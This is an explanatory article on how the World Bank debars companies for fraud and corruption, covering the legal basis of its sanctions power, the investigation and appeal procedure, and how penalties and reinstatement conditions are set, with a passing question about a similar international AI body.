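# World Bank debarment: how an international body sanctions companies directly, and whether an AI body could do the same

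## What gives the World Bank power over private companies?

Debarment is a public ban on a company or person receiving contracts that a development bank finances. In March the World Bank (2026) debarred three African firms in the PwC accounting network for 21 months. The firms had obtained confidential information from officials on an electricity project in Ethiopia to influence the award of a consultancy contract. One of them had also misrepresented the experts it would assign to another job. The firms admitted misconduct in a settlement. Until they complete the term and meet the Bank's conditions for release, neither they nor any affiliate they control can work on a project the Bank finances.

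No judge took part in this, and the PwC firms are not party to any treaty with the Bank. International organisations mostly deal with states and leave companies to national law, so a body that punishes companies directly is rare. It is an obvious model for anyone who wants an international AI body to punish AI developers directly. Whether the model would work for AI depends first on where the Bank's power comes from. The Bank gets its power mostly from contracts and from holding the money.

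### Who borrows and who hires

The World Bank Group belongs to its member states. *The World Bank's Sanctions System* (Dubois, Fielder and colleagues, 2018), an account by Bank staff, lists five institutions in the group. The International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD) began in 1945 with the job of helping to rebuild Europe. The International Development Association (IDA) gives grants and cheap credits to the poorest countries. Together, these two are usually called "the World Bank", or just "the Bank". The sanctions system also covers the International Finance Corporation, which invests in private businesses, and the Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency, which insures foreign investors. It does not cover the fifth institution, a centre for settling investment disputes.

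The World Bank usually lends to governments. Its *IBRD Articles of Agreement* (2012), the founding treaty in its current text, also allow it to lend to a province or a business if the member state or its central bank guarantees repayment. The borrower plans the road or power line, runs the tender, picks the winner and signs the contract. The Bank finances the project and reviews some of the purchasing beforehand and some afterwards. In slides for a June workshop in Dhaka, the World Bank (2026) reported $250 billion in active commitments to this kind of lending, which it calls investment project financing. Transport, energy and water accounted for almost half of the contracts in fiscal years 2020 to 2024.

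A contractor signs its agreement with a ministry or a state power company, so the Bank is not a party to the contract from which it excludes the firm. The Bank's power over the firm comes indirectly, through a series of documents that each pass an obligation to the next party.

### From the founding treaty to the bidding documents

The World Bank's power over private companies starts with its Articles. Article III, Section 5(b) obliges the Bank to make arrangements so that borrowers use a loan "only for the purposes for which the loan was granted", with attention to economy and efficiency and without regard to politics. Section 5(c) gives the Bank a practical way to control this. The Bank keeps the loan in an account and lets the borrower draw on it only for project expenses as they arise.

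Section 5(b) gives the Bank a fiduciary duty, the duty of someone who looks after other people's money. Nothing in it concerns bribery, contractors or bans, so a power over companies has to be inferred. If the Bank must make arrangements to protect its loans, then keeping dishonest firms away from them is one such arrangement. The Bank makes this argument in its *Guidelines on Preventing and Combating Fraud and Corruption* (2016), which present its anti-corruption rules as an important element of the arrangements that the Articles require. The reading is fair but hardly inevitable. The Bank operated under the same sentence for half a century without building a sanctions system on it, and the words about politics, if anything, weighed against doing so. Dubois and colleagues recall that international lenders used to regard corruption as a minor transaction cost, or as a political issue that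 they had no right to tackle.

The Articles bind the Bank and its member states. The loan agreement binds the particular borrower, and it brings the Guidelines in as terms of the loan. (The 2016 version is still in force, according to the World Bank's *Sanctions System* web page.) Under the Guidelines the borrower promises to write at least four things into its contract with every recipient of loan money:

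- The recipient must follow the Guidelines.
- The recipient must let the Bank inspect its project accounts and have them audited.
- The borrower may suspend or end the contract early if the Bank declares the recipient ineligible.
- The recipient must pay back any part of the loan that fraud or corruption has touched.

Contractors then have to put similar terms into agreements with their own subcontractors, so the obligations travel down the supply chain with the money.

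In the Guidelines, the World Bank also reserves the right to sanction any individual or entity other than a member country. It may publicly declare a sanctioned party ineligible, for a fixed time or indefinitely, to win a Bank-financed contract, to profit from one, for example as a subcontractor, or to take part in any other project that the Bank finances in whole or in part. The Bank can also sanction losing bidders, such as a firm that forged a certificate but did not get the contract.

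Without the company's agreement, these rules would bind only the Bank and the borrower. The company agrees through the bidding documents, whose terms it must accept in order to bid. Borrowers buy goods and services under the World Bank's *Procurement Regulations for IPF Borrowers* (7th ed., 2025), which make compliance with the Guidelines compulsory, according to a World Bank (2025) presentation. Bidding documents from Bhutan, for example, include an annex, the World Bank's *Fraud and Corruption* (2025), which opens with an instruction that nobody may modify it. The annex applies to bidders, consultants, contractors and suppliers, as well as their subcontractors, their agents ("whether declared or not") and all of their personnel.

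This consent is real enough for a firm with a legal department, but it is weaker further down the supply chain. *Strings attached*, a Financier Worldwide article on compliance in such projects, warns that a company bidding to sell goods or services to a project might not even realise that development-bank money is involved. Weak consent matters more when the Bank wants to inspect a company's books, which requires the company's agreement, than when it wants to exclude the company from the next project. Exclusion requires hardly any agreement, because no company has a right to be paid out of someone else's loan.

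### Why no court has to act

The World Bank's main sanction is to exclude a company from contracts under its loans, so it doesn't need what a state needs to fine a company: a law that applies to the company, a court with jurisdiction and a way of collecting. The Bank puts the company's name on a public, searchable list of ineligible firms and individuals, and borrowers stop awarding it those contracts. Borrowers have good reason to comply. The World Bank's *User Friendly Version of the Anti Corruption Guidelines*, a plain-language pamphlet, says that the Bank does not sanction governments as such, but that if a borrower fails in its obligations, the Bank may suspend payments, cancel money it has not yet paid out or demand early repayment. A debarred company also cannot easily get a national court to lift the ban, because the Bank, as an international organisation, has legal immunity from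 national courts.

This power is narrow. Søreide, Gröning and Wandall (2016), in *An Efficient Anticorruption Sanctions Regime?*, point out that a development bank lacks the usual law enforcement tools, such as the authority to summon people to court, and that on its own it can only exclude parties from the finance it offers. Repayment of stolen money fits this pattern less well than debarment, because the company has to hand something over, and if it refuses, the borrower has to pursue it under the contract.

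The Bank's power also extends only to contracts that it finances. Ncube (2026), in *World Bank Bars Kenya's eCitizen Builder Over a Somalia Contract*, reports that the Bank has barred the company Webmasters Kenya and its founder from Bank-financed contracts until June 2031, over a proposal for a project in Somalia. The company also built eCitizen, the Kenyan government's platform for online services. Odongo, in *Why eCitizen empire is under scrutiny*, describes concern in Kenya about the company's role in the platform, but the ban itself can do no more than raise concern, because Kenya decides what to buy with its own revenue. Other development banks apply the World Bank's longer bans too, but only to projects that they finance themselves.

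The Guidelines exclude even some of the Bank's own lending, namely development policy operations, which support a government's budget and reforms rather than a particular project. The exclusion does not apply if the Bank and the borrower agree on specified uses for the money. When the Bank cannot connect its money to a purchase, it has no contractor to hold to any terms.

State ownership, however, does not protect a firm that competes for contracts. In May the World Bank (2026) debarred China National Technical Import & Export Corporation, a state-owned enterprise in Beijing, for 18 months. The company had failed to disclose contract commitments and litigation when bidding on energy projects in Pakistan, Bangladesh and the Maldives.

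### What counts as misconduct

The Bank punishes five kinds of misconduct, which it calls sanctionable practices. The definitions in the World Bank's Guidelines are short and broad:

- A corrupt practice is offering, giving, receiving or soliciting anything of value, directly or indirectly, to influence another party's actions improperly. The everyday case is the kickback, in which a builder wins a road contract and passes a percentage of the price to the official who steered it. The World Bank (2017) debarred the firm Consia Consultants for 14 years in a case that included payments to officials to influence contract awards.
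- A fraudulent practice is any act or omission that knowingly or recklessly misleads someone, or tries to, in order to gain a benefit or avoid an obligation. A builder that invents past jobs to qualify for a tender commits fraud. The World Bank's *Niger* press release of August 2026 concerns a case about this simple: a construction company and its owner got 35 months for false experience documents and a false tax certificate. Plain carelessness is not enough.
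- A collusive practice is an arrangement between two or more parties to achieve an improper purpose. Rival firms might agree in advance which of them will win, with the others putting in bids that are too high on purpose.
- A coercive practice is harming a party or its property, or threatening to, in order to influence what someone does. In the World Bank pamphlet's example, representatives of one company hold a rival's staff captive so that the rival misses the deadline for bids.
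- An obstructive practice is destroying, falsifying or hiding evidence, lying to the Bank's investigators or intimidating witnesses, so as to impede an investigation. Blocking an audit that the contract allows also counts, so a contractor that simply refuses to show its invoices is at risk.

The scheme need not work. If a bidder offers a bribe and the official turns it down, the offer is still a corrupt practice.

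The World Bank has no search warrants and cannot send police to seize a company's ledger. But it can treat a refusal to produce the ledger as obstruction, which is misconduct in itself, because the company accepted audits when it took the contract. The Bank added this offence only in 2006. Until then, as the Bank concedes in its pamphlet, a firm could escape sanctions by obstructing an investigation so thoroughly that the Bank never gathered enough evidence of other misconduct.

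### Who decides, and since when

The Bank's Integrity Vice Presidency (INT) investigates and brings cases. The Suspension and Debarment Officer (SDO), a Bank official, then reviews the evidence and recommends a sanction. In a brochure, the Bank likens the SDO to an administrative judge. If a case is contested, the Sanctions Board, a panel of seven members from outside the Bank, considers it afresh and makes the final decision.

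For its first fifty years, the Bank had no power to sanction firms for fraud and corruption. Companies routinely paid bribes to win public contracts abroad, and Dubois and colleagues note that many countries let them deduct the bribes from their taxes; France, Germany and Australia still did in the late 1990s. The United States outlawed foreign bribery in 1977 but for a long time barely enforced the law, partly because it feared upsetting allies. In 1996, the Bank's president, James Wolfensohn, called corruption a cancer in a speech, and that same year the Bank gave itself the power to sanction firms in its procurement rules.

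A Sanctions Committee followed in 1998. It reviewed cases and made recommendations to the president, who could debar the firm or issue a letter of reprimand. In 2002 Richard Thornburgh, a former US Attorney General and UN undersecretary, evaluated this process for the Bank and recommended splitting it into two tiers. The Bank's executive directors, who represent the member states, approved the change in 2004. They created the post now called the SDO and replaced the Committee with the Sanctions Board, which could decide cases itself instead of advising the president.

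Before the reforms of 2006, the rules covered little besides procurement. According to the World Bank pamphlet, the Bank could not sanction a commercial bank that passed on its money as small loans and demanded kickbacks from the local borrowers, or a charity that ran a project for the government and submitted false accounts. The reforms broadened the definitions to cover anyone who receives loan money or influences how a borrower spends it.

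The Bank appointed its first evaluation officers in 2007, and the two-tier system began work. The old Committee's procedures of August 2001 still governed cases through July 2007, according to the Bank's explanations to its list of debarred firms.

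## How does a case go from complaint to decision?

Most companies that the World Bank sanctions never go before the Sanctions Board, because they settle with INT or let the sanction that the SDO recommends take effect. The World Bank's *Bank Procedure* (2023), in force since 30 November 2023, sets out the rules for projects that the IBRD and IDA finance. The Bank Group's insurance arm, the Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency, has its own rules, and the World Bank's newsletter *Sanctions Board Insights* (2026) announced a new version of them from December 2025.

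This section follows a case from Liberia because the respondent contested it before both the SDO and the Board. The World Bank's *Sanctions Board Decision No. 139* (2022) concerns a man who managed the finance ministry's data centre from June 2013 to February 2019, as a consultant under contracts that the Bank financed. The 2016 rules applied to his case. The 2023 revision changed how the Bank treats successor companies and evidence that INT wants to withhold from the accused, but it kept the steps in the same order.

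### Complaint and investigation

A case can start with a complaint to INT or with an audit. INT chooses which complaints to pursue, and the *Bank Procedure* contains no test for opening an investigation. The procedure's tests apply only when INT seeks to have someone suspended or sanctioned.

INT investigates under the inspection rights in the Bank's contracts and procurement guidelines, as an article in the National Law Review explains. It asks for documents and talks to people, and it did both in the case of Webmasters Kenya, which the Bank barred in June over work in Somalia. Webmasters had proposed two experts for a $330,000 contract, with signed statements that they were available. According to Odongo, INT contacted the experts, who replied that they had never agreed to take part and did not know the company had named them. The company's founder had signed on their behalf. The Bank also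 tried to audit the company's contracts, but the company failed to produce most of the documents, despite several reminders and extended deadlines. The Sanctions Board counted that as misconduct too.

A company under investigation has few good options. It risks an accusation of obstruction if it refuses an audit, and cooperating may shorten any ban it later receives. It can keep its communications with its lawyers private, and it can negotiate a settlement before INT files a formal accusation.

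In the Liberian case, INT concluded that the data centre manager had taken $2,000 in about October 2015 and $1,000 in May 2016 from a company that supplied backup power. INT alleged that in return he had helped the company win orders and get its deliveries accepted and its invoices processed. INT also accused him of steering a maintenance contract to another company in 2018, partly by leaking the draft technical requirements to that company's staff before the ministry published them.

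### The accusation

To start sanctions proceedings, the head of INT must believe there is "sufficient evidence" of a sanctionable practice. The World Bank defines this as evidence that supports a reasonable belief that the respondent more likely than not engaged in the misconduct. This is a fairly low bar, since INT doesn't have to be sure that the misconduct happened.

INT then sends the SDO a Statement of Accusations and Evidence. The statement sets out the facts, attaches the evidence, and names the respondents and any affiliates that INT also wants to sanction. An affiliate is a company or person that controls the respondent (such as a parent company), is controlled by it, or is under common control with it. INT must include any evidence it has that tends to clear the respondent or make the misconduct less serious, and must disclose any such evidence it finds later.

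The statement must be filed within ten years, though the decision can come much later. In cases under the Bank's procurement or consultant guidelines, the ten years run from the completion of the contract, and in other cases from the misconduct. In March the Sanctions Board debarred Aktif Elektroteknik, a Turkish engineering company, for at least 15 months over payments to officials of Iraq's electricity ministry during a tender in 2016. The law firm Willkie's *World Bank debars Turkish engineering company for corrupt and fraudulent practices* (2026) notes that at least seven years had passed since the misconduct and five since the Bank audited the company. The Board gave the company substantial credit for the delay.

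### The SDO's notice and the temporary suspension

The SDO independently judges whether there is sufficient evidence, the same test INT applies. At this point the SDO has only INT's statement, because the company has not yet had a chance to answer it. If the evidence is insufficient, the SDO can send the matter back to INT for more work. Otherwise, the SDO issues a Notice of Sanctions Proceedings, which contains a recommended sanction and has INT's statement attached.

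The company might not see all of the evidence. INT can ask the SDO to withhold an item if disclosing it might endanger someone, break a promise to a participant in the Bank's voluntary disclosure programme, or violate the Bank's staff rules. INT must also show that the company could still meaningfully answer the accusations without the item. The company does not see INT's request, but the notice must mention that the SDO has withheld something.

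If the SDO recommends a debarment of more than six months, a temporary suspension starts automatically and lasts until the case is over. It has the same effect as a debarment, and the company cannot sign a material change to an existing Bank-financed contract. The suspension applies across the World Bank Group, and the Bank posts it on Client Connection, its website for borrowers.

Under the World Bank's rules, the suspension takes effect on the day the SDO mails the notice or gives it to a courier, but the deadlines for a reply run only from delivery. A company can become ineligible a few days before it learns that there is a case against it. A respondent cannot avoid delivery by refusing the notice or moving away. If reasonable efforts to find a current address fail, the Bank can leave a sealed letter at the last known one. If it has no address, it posts a notice on its website for at least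 30 days and treats that as delivery.

On 20 July 2021, the SDO issued the notice to the Liberian data centre manager and suspended him and any company he controlled. The SDO recommended debarment with conditional release after at least seven years, having increased the penalty because the corruption was part of a repeated pattern and found no mitigating factors.

### Suspension before the investigation is over

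Suppose that INT already has strong evidence against a builder but needs eight more months to trace all the payments, and meanwhile the builder keeps bidding for new contracts. INT can ask the SDO for an early temporary suspension. Because the company would lose business before INT has even finished its investigation, the conditions are stricter:

- The head of INT must believe that there is already sufficient evidence, and that INT is highly likely to complete the investigation successfully and file its statement within a year.
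- INT must describe what evidence it still has to gather, estimate in good faith how long this will take and assure the SDO that it is working on the case diligently.
- The SDO must agree that the evidence is sufficient, and must consider the misconduct serious enough for a debarment of at least two years.

An early suspension lasts six months. INT can request one extension of up to six more, but must do so by the end of the fifth month. The suspension lapses if INT has not filed its statement when the time runs out; otherwise it continues until the proceedings end.

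The company has 30 days to explain in writing why the SDO should withdraw the notice, and the SDO then has 30 days to consider the explanation. INT must pass on any evidence in the company's favour that it finds during the rest of the investigation, and the SDO can end the suspension at any time if the notice contained a manifest error. However, INT can ask the SDO to withhold evidence from the company if disclosing it would seriously harm the investigation, a reason that is not permitted once the investigation is over. The company may therefore know less about the case when it has to defend itself than it would later.

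### The company's explanation

After an ordinary notice, the company again has 30 days to send the SDO an explanation, in a single document of up to 20 pages, with evidence attached. The SDO then has 30 days to act on it, and can withdraw the notice, lower the recommended sanction or lift the suspension. To withdraw the notice, the SDO must find a manifest error or some other clear reason to consider the evidence insufficient. INT can file a new statement after a withdrawal if it has additional information.

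A respondent's explanation rarely ends a case. From fiscal year 2007 to fiscal year 2025, the Suspension and Debarment Officer (SDO) received 195 explanations, according to the World Bank's *Sanctions System Data Companion*. Of these, 151 changed nothing, 40 led to a lower recommended sanction and 4 ended the case. In another 446 instances, the respondent sent no explanation.

The figure of 4 in 195 is low because the SDO has already filtered out cases with weak evidence by this stage, and will only reverse that judgement for a clear reason. A company that admits part of the misconduct and asks for leniency has better odds, since about one explanation in five led the SDO to reduce the recommended sanction.

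The Liberian respondent partly took this route. In his explanation, dated 1 October 2021, he disputed the corruption charge and asked for a lighter sanction for the collusion. The SDO refused to withdraw the notice but gave him credit for accepting some responsibility and for taking limited steps to put things right. This reduced the recommended minimum from seven years to five years and seven months.

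### The appeal

A company that wants a decision from the Sanctions Board must file a response within 90 days of the notice's delivery. It can contest the accusations, the recommended sanction or both, even if it never sent the SDO an explanation. The 90 days include the time for the explanation, so if the company and the SDO each use their full 30 days, the company has about a month left to decide whether to appeal.

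If the company does nothing, the sanction that the SDO recommended takes effect at once, and the case ends quickly. For example, the SDO issued a notice to the firm Cairo Consult on 24 October 2023 over a project in Nairobi. The World Bank's *Notice of Uncontested Sanctions Proceeding* (2024) in that case is dated 15 March 2024, less than five months later.

If the company does respond, INT has 30 days to reply. The Board's chair can extend deadlines and admit new evidence that either side obtains after the deadline. Submissions must be in English, and a company must translate the relevant parts of its exhibits. Both sides must keep the record confidential. A company may show it to its lawyers, or disclose it when a court or law requires, but if it discusses the record with anyone else, it can face a heavier sanction or a separate one.

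The Liberian respondent filed his response late, on 2 December 2021, and then asked for an extension, which the chair granted the next day. INT replied on 28 January 2022.

### The Sanctions Board

The Board considers the case afresh and can disregard the SDO's recommendation. It decides whether the respondent more likely than not engaged in the misconduct. INT must prove this first. If it does, the burden shifts to the respondent to show that, more likely than not, its conduct was not a sanctionable practice. The SDO applies a similar test but needs only a reasonable belief based on INT's evidence, while the Board must reach its own conclusion after reading the respondent's answer.

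Formal rules of evidence do not apply. The Board can consider hearsay and give it whatever weight it thinks right, and it can infer what a company knew or intended from the circumstances. The company has no general right to search the Bank's files for documents that might help it.

Either side can have a hearing by asking for one, and the chair can also call one. The World Bank's rules make it quite unlike a trial:

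- The hearing is closed to the public.
- INT presents its case, the company answers, and INT may reply. Both must keep to the arguments and evidence in their written submissions.
- The company may bring a lawyer at its own expense.
- Only the Board can call and question witnesses, and neither side may cross-examine them.
- The Board may hold it against a party if it refuses to answer a question or answers untruthfully.

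Nobody asked for a hearing in the Liberian case, and the chair put two questions to the parties in writing that they had not properly addressed. One was whether the Bank had authority over what the respondent did as acting director of the ministry's technology unit, a job he had also held for part of the period. This mattered because the Bank has a longstanding policy of not sanctioning government officials for official acts. INT answered on 24 May 2022 that the Bank did have authority, because he was still serving as an official whom it paid under the projects. The respondent replied on 31 May that he had acted as a government official and that the job had no direct link to the projects.

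The respondent admitted that he had influenced the award of the maintenance contract but claimed to have acted on his supervisor's instructions. The chair also asked what INT had done to interview the supervisor. INT had not tried to interview him or her, and argued that it could prove the respondent's part in the scheme without doing so. The respondent argued that the omission supported his claim that he had played only a minor role.

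A panel of three Board members met in June 2022, and the Board issued its decision on 22 September. It found the respondent liable for both corruption and collusion and debarred him for at least two years and ten months from that date. The Board must take time under suspension into account when it sets a sanction, and he had already been suspended for 14 months. He therefore faced at least four years of ineligibility in total, still well short of the SDO's five years and seven months, which would have come on top of his time under suspension.

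The Board publishes its decisions in full, with reasons. They take effect immediately and cannot be appealed, though in rare cases the Board will reconsider one, for instance because of a clerical error or decisive new evidence. If the Board finds the evidence insufficient, the case and any suspension end, and the Bank withholds the respondent's name. INT can bring the case again with evidence that was not available before, if it does so within the ten-year limit.

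Contested cases are slow. The World Bank's figures for fiscal years 2016 to 2025 add up to an average of 10.2 months from appeal to decision, or 11.3 months in cases with a hearing. Those averages exclude the time between the notice and the appeal. For example, the World Bank's *Sanctions Board Decision No. 145* concerned a firm, its owner, and projects in Afghanistan and Kazakhstan. The notice was dated 2 April 2024, and the Board held a hearing on 27 February 2025. It found the evidence insufficient on 25 June 2025, almost 15 months after the notice.

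### Settlement

INT and a company can settle at any time until the Board issues its decision. If proceedings have already begun, they can jointly ask the SDO to pause them for talks. The SDO grants such requests as a matter of course, for up to 60 days at first and 90 in total, and all deadlines stop running during the pause.

A signed agreement goes to the SDO, along with a statement from both sides that the company entered into it freely and with full knowledge of the terms. The SDO reviews whether the company agreed freely and whether the terms manifestly violate the Bank's sanctions rules, but does not reconsider whether the company is guilty. If the agreement passes, the SDO imposes the sanction in it and the case is closed. If it fails, the agreement lapses and neither side loses anything by having signed it. An agreement can also put a case on hold while the company meets certain conditions,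 and if the company breaks them, the case resumes where it stopped.

So a settlement replaces two decisions by people outside INT, on guilt and on the penalty, with a negotiation and a fairly light check. In April, for example, the World Bank (2026) announced a settlement that debarred Roger Bokandenga, a Congolese national, for 21 months with conditional release over corruption in a project to support small businesses.

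A company that settles before the SDO issues a notice avoids the ordinary temporary suspension. It may also avoid debarment altogether. All four of the conditional non-debarments that the Bank imposed in fiscal 2025 came from settlements. This sanction leaves the recipient eligible for contracts as long as it meets set conditions in time. All 12 respondents that let the SDO's recommendation stand that year were debarred. Some of this difference may arise because companies with good lawyers and minor offences are more likely to negotiate early.

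### How many cases get to the end

Very few complaints lead to a sanctions case. The law firm Mayer Brown's *The World Bank Group* (2026) summarises the Bank's annual report for fiscal 2025, which ran from July 2024 to June 2025:

| Stage | Who acts | Number in fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints received | INT | 4,268 |
| Actionable complaints | INT | 371 |
| Investigations of outside parties opened | INT | 65 |
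| Investigations of outside parties completed | INT | 54 |
| Sanctions cases sent to the SDO | INT | 19 |
| Notices of Sanctions Proceedings issued | SDO | 13 |
| Decisions issued | Sanctions Board | 2 |

These figures count what happened at each stage during the year, and do not follow one group of complaints to the end. The 20 cases the SDO reviewed, for instance, include some that had arrived the year before. Still, the largest drop comes at the start, where INT alone decides. Fewer than one complaint in ten was actionable, and INT opened about one investigation for every 66 complaints. The SDO also returned several cases to INT because the evidence was insufficient. It issued 13 notices and temporarily suspended 16 firms and two individuals.

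Some cases end in a settlement instead of a contested decision. The SDO reviewed 19 settlements in fiscal 2025. Mayer Brown says in one place that INT submitted 19 and in another that it submitted 20. The extra one may involve a project of the International Finance Corporation, whose cases go to a different officer.

Both of the Board's decisions that year went against INT. In the World Bank's *Sanctions Board Decision No. 144* (2025), about a firm on a project in China, the Board found the evidence insufficient, as it had in the case about Afghanistan and Kazakhstan. The two decisions show that the Board is willing to reject cases that INT and the SDO both considered strong enough. But two cases are too few to say that INT usually loses, and the Board's next two published decisions, against Aktif and Webmasters, went in INT's favour.

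Contested cases are also unusual over the long run. The World Bank reports that from fiscal 2007 to fiscal 2025 it sanctioned 850 respondents in the public projects it finances. Half of them, 425, did not contest the SDO's recommendation. Another 263 settled, and the Board sanctioned the remaining 162. These totals leave out respondents the Board cleared, so they somewhat understate how many contested their cases. Mayer Brown gives an average appeal rate of 21% for fiscal 2021 to 2025.

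Some of the companies that give up presumably know they are guilty. The temporary suspension probably discourages others from appealing. A company facing a recommended ban of 18 months can accept it and start serving it. If it appeals, it will probably wait ten months or more for a decision, and it cannot win new Bank-financed contracts in the meantime. Even if the Board clears the company, it will have been shut out for more than half the length of the recommended ban.

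## How are penalties set, and how does a company get back in?

For every kind of misconduct, the SDO and the Sanctions Board start from a three-year debarment with conditional release. The company is shut out for at least three years and stays out until it satisfies the Bank that it has reformed. The World Bank's *WBG Sanctioning Guidelines* (2024) set this starting point, list the alternatives and suggest how much to add or take off for the facts of a case. Decision-makers may depart from these numbers.

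The World Bank lists 28 debarments from its own cases in fiscal 2025, and 21 of them had minimum terms below three years. The shortest minimum term was 15 months, and the longest was five years and five months, for an Indonesian consultancy that settled a case of fraud, corruption and obstruction.

### The types of sanction

All 28 debarments took the form of **debarment with conditional release**. World Bank (2025) announced one of them, a settlement that debarred Xinjiang Xiaohaizi, a Chinese construction company, for 15 months because it had subcontracted work on an earthquake reconstruction project without prior approval. A company that meets its conditions early must still wait for the minimum term to end, unless the original decision allows an earlier date. The guidelines suggest such a clause for bans of more than ten years, so that a reformed company could apply for release after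 ten.

**Fixed-term debarment** is a ban that ends on a set date, with no conditions. It is suitable when a company already runs a sound compliance programme, when the misconduct was by a lone employee who has since left, or when the ban is too short for conditions to be practical. The Bank imposed none in its own cases in fiscal 2025, though it enforced several from other development banks, such as a four-and-a-half-year ban on Romain Pison, from France, for fraud. The World Bank's *Sanctions Board Decision No. 136* (2022) imposed a two-year fixed-term debarment on an individual for corruption and fraud in Romania.

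The guidelines reserve **indefinite debarment** for severe misconduct where the Bank sees no reasonable prospect of reform. It usually applies to individuals, companies they closely hold, and shell companies. The Bank imposed none in fiscal 2025. In March 2024, it created a procedure for releasing certain individuals whom it had permanently debarred under its 1998 and 2001 rules.

Under **conditional non-debarment**, a company stays eligible as long as it meets its conditions. This might suit a parent company that failed to supervise a subsidiary, or a company that has already made most of the necessary reforms. One of the four sanctions of this kind in fiscal 2025 was an 18-month sanction on the Dutch aid organisation Cordaid for fraud in the Central African Republic.

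A **letter of reprimand** is a public letter for minor or isolated misconduct, for example by a junior employee who played a small part in a scheme. The fiscal 2025 list contains none.

**Restitution.** The respondent pays money back to the borrowing country or the project. The guidelines reserve this for exceptional cases, such as fraud in carrying out a contract where the loss can be calculated. In fiscal 2025 IQVIA's Indian consulting arm received an 18-month conditional non-debarment for fraud and had to pay $200,000 in restitution. It had agreed to pay in a settlement, without which the Bank would find restitution hard to collect.

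Decision-makers can combine sanctions, as in the IQVIA case, or have one turn into another. For example, a debarment might become a conditional non-debarment after a year or two, so the company can bid again while it finishes its reforms.

### Adding and subtracting

The guidelines suggest these changes to the three-year starting point:

| Factor | Suggested change |
|---|---|
| Severity, such as an elaborate scheme or the involvement of senior managers | Add 1 to 5 years |
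| Harm to public safety or to the project | Add 1 to 5 years |
| Interference with the investigation | Add 1 to 3 years |
| Breach of confidentiality | Add 1 to 3 years |
| An earlier sanction by the World Bank Group or another development bank | Add 1 to 10 years |
| Minor role in the misconduct | Take off up to 25% |
| Undue pressure | Take off up to 25% |
| Voluntary corrective action | Take off up to 50% |
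| Passage of time since the misconduct | Take off up to 50% |
| Cooperation with the investigation | Take off up to 50% |

The earlier a company admits misconduct, the more credit it gets. If it dismisses the culprit only when a sanction is looming, the decision-maker may see that as calculation rather than remorse. Voluntarily staying out of Bank-financed tenders can count as cooperation. A company generally gets no credit for delays it caused itself, for example by hiding evidence.

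The guidelines have no formula for combining the percentages. Decision-makers can't always add them up, because three reductions of 50% would exceed the whole ban. The guidelines also set no figure for the credit for time under temporary suspension.

Before weighing these factors, the decision-maker chooses whether to count misconduct separately or together, which can matter more than most of them. If a company has committed two distinct kinds of misconduct, the decision-maker can punish each separately, which doubles the starting point to six years. If the incidents are closely related, it can instead treat them as a single practice and add as little as one year for severity.

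### A case in numbers

The World Bank's *Notice of Uncontested Sanctions Proceedings* (2025) in the case of Yunnan Anry, a machinery company, gives a simple example of how a penalty is set. INT accused the company of collusion for receiving and using confidential information from the office managing a highway project in China, and of obstruction for refusing to answer INT's messages and requests for documents. The SDO gave credit for the time that had passed, applied no other factor and recommended a minimum debarment of three years.

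The notice does not show the calculation. But the SDO must have started from more than three years, since a reduction with nothing added would otherwise have produced a shorter ban. The simplest sum that fits is:

- Three years for collusion and three for obstruction make six.
- The full 50% reduction for the passage of time leaves three.

The company did not contest this, and the ban took effect on 22 April 2025. It can therefore be released in April 2028 at the earliest, almost three and a half years after the SDO's notice, which would have suspended the company automatically.

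The same method fits an older case, decided under the previous guidelines. The World Bank's *Notice of Uncontested Sanctions Proceedings* (2024) reports that Perfect Dredging colluded with two other companies to offer the same dredger in several bids for a contract in Myanmar, and submitted fraudulent documents. Its managing director played a central role, and the SDO found no mitigating factors. Three years for each practice and one for the managing director's role would give seven years, which was the minimum term. Perfect Dredging and Yunnan Anry had each committed two kinds of misconduct, and most of the gap between their bans comes from the credit Yunnan Anry got for the passage of time.

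Penalties in contested cases are harder to predict. Mayer Brown notes that the Board often imposes shorter bans than the SDO recommends. For example, the Board roughly halved the ban recommended for the Liberian data centre manager, partly to account for the time he had already spent suspended.

### What the 2024 revision changed

The current guidelines took effect on 31 October 2024 and were the first revision since 2011. The Sanctions Board's secretariat, in a World Bank newsletter, describes the aim as reflecting existing practice better and stressing the flexibility of decision-makers. Hogan Lovells' *World Bank Group updates sanctions framework for first time*, an analysis by a law firm that represents companies in these cases, picks out several changes:

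- Breach of confidentiality is now an aggravating factor. The SDO had in fact already applied it in April 2024, in the case about Afghanistan and Kazakhstan in which the World Bank's Sanctions Board later found the evidence insufficient.
- Undue pressure is now a mitigating factor. It covers a respondent whom an official, a manager or someone else in authority threatened or intimidated into the misconduct. Hogan Lovells thinks that economic extortion might qualify, without any threat of violence. A plea that everyone in the country pays bribes does not.
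- Only earlier sanctions by development banks now count as past misconduct. A company with a bribery conviction in a national court can therefore come before the Bank as a first offender.
- The guidelines now explain when interference with an investigation should lengthen a ban and when it is a separate offence. The answer depends on how much the interference affected the investigation and whether it relates to the other misconduct.

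The last change can shorten a company's debarment by a couple of years, because a separate offence has its own three-year starting point, while interference might add only one year. Hogan Lovells reports that obstruction typically survives as a separate charge only when INT has no other charge, though the Yunnan Anry case was an exception.

### Affiliates, parents and successors

The SDO's notices extend a ban to every company that the respondent controls, directly or indirectly, because a ban on one company would achieve little if its owner could bid through another. In the Myanmar case the SDO also debarred an individual, Arputharaj Job Robinson Devaraj, for seven years, so any firm he controls is ineligible too. The Bank can also sanction a subsidiary by name. Orrick's *Multilateral Development Banks Issue Debarment Notices for Fraudulent and Obstructive Practices* (2025) describes how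 GenKey and its subsidiary GenKey Africa were debarred for the same length of time.

The standard wording covers only companies the respondent controls, so INT has to specifically seek a sanction against a parent company. The parent's sanction should depend on its own share of the blame. If it only failed to supervise, a reprimand or a conditional non-debarment may be enough.

Control is also fairly easy to disguise. A debarred builder could move its staff, machines and customers into a new company that the owner's cousin holds on paper, and the builder would not visibly control it. The Bank's 2023 rules deal with this by defining a successor as an entity that carries on a significant part of a sanctioned company's business, whoever owns the shares. The Sanctions Board had complained in 2017 that the rules did not define the term. INT can ask the SDO to extend the ban to the successor, which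 has 15 days to object and can appeal to the Board.

Under the successor rule, an honest company that buys a debarred business may also take on its ban, although Hogan Lovells says the buyer may be able to negotiate a more limited extension with INT. The rule only works if INT notices the new company.

### What a company must do to return

The Integrity Compliance Office (ICO) decides whether a sanctioned party has met its conditions. It is part of INT, the unit that brought the case, but works independently of the investigators. The SDO or the Board sets the conditions in general terms, and the ICO works out the details.

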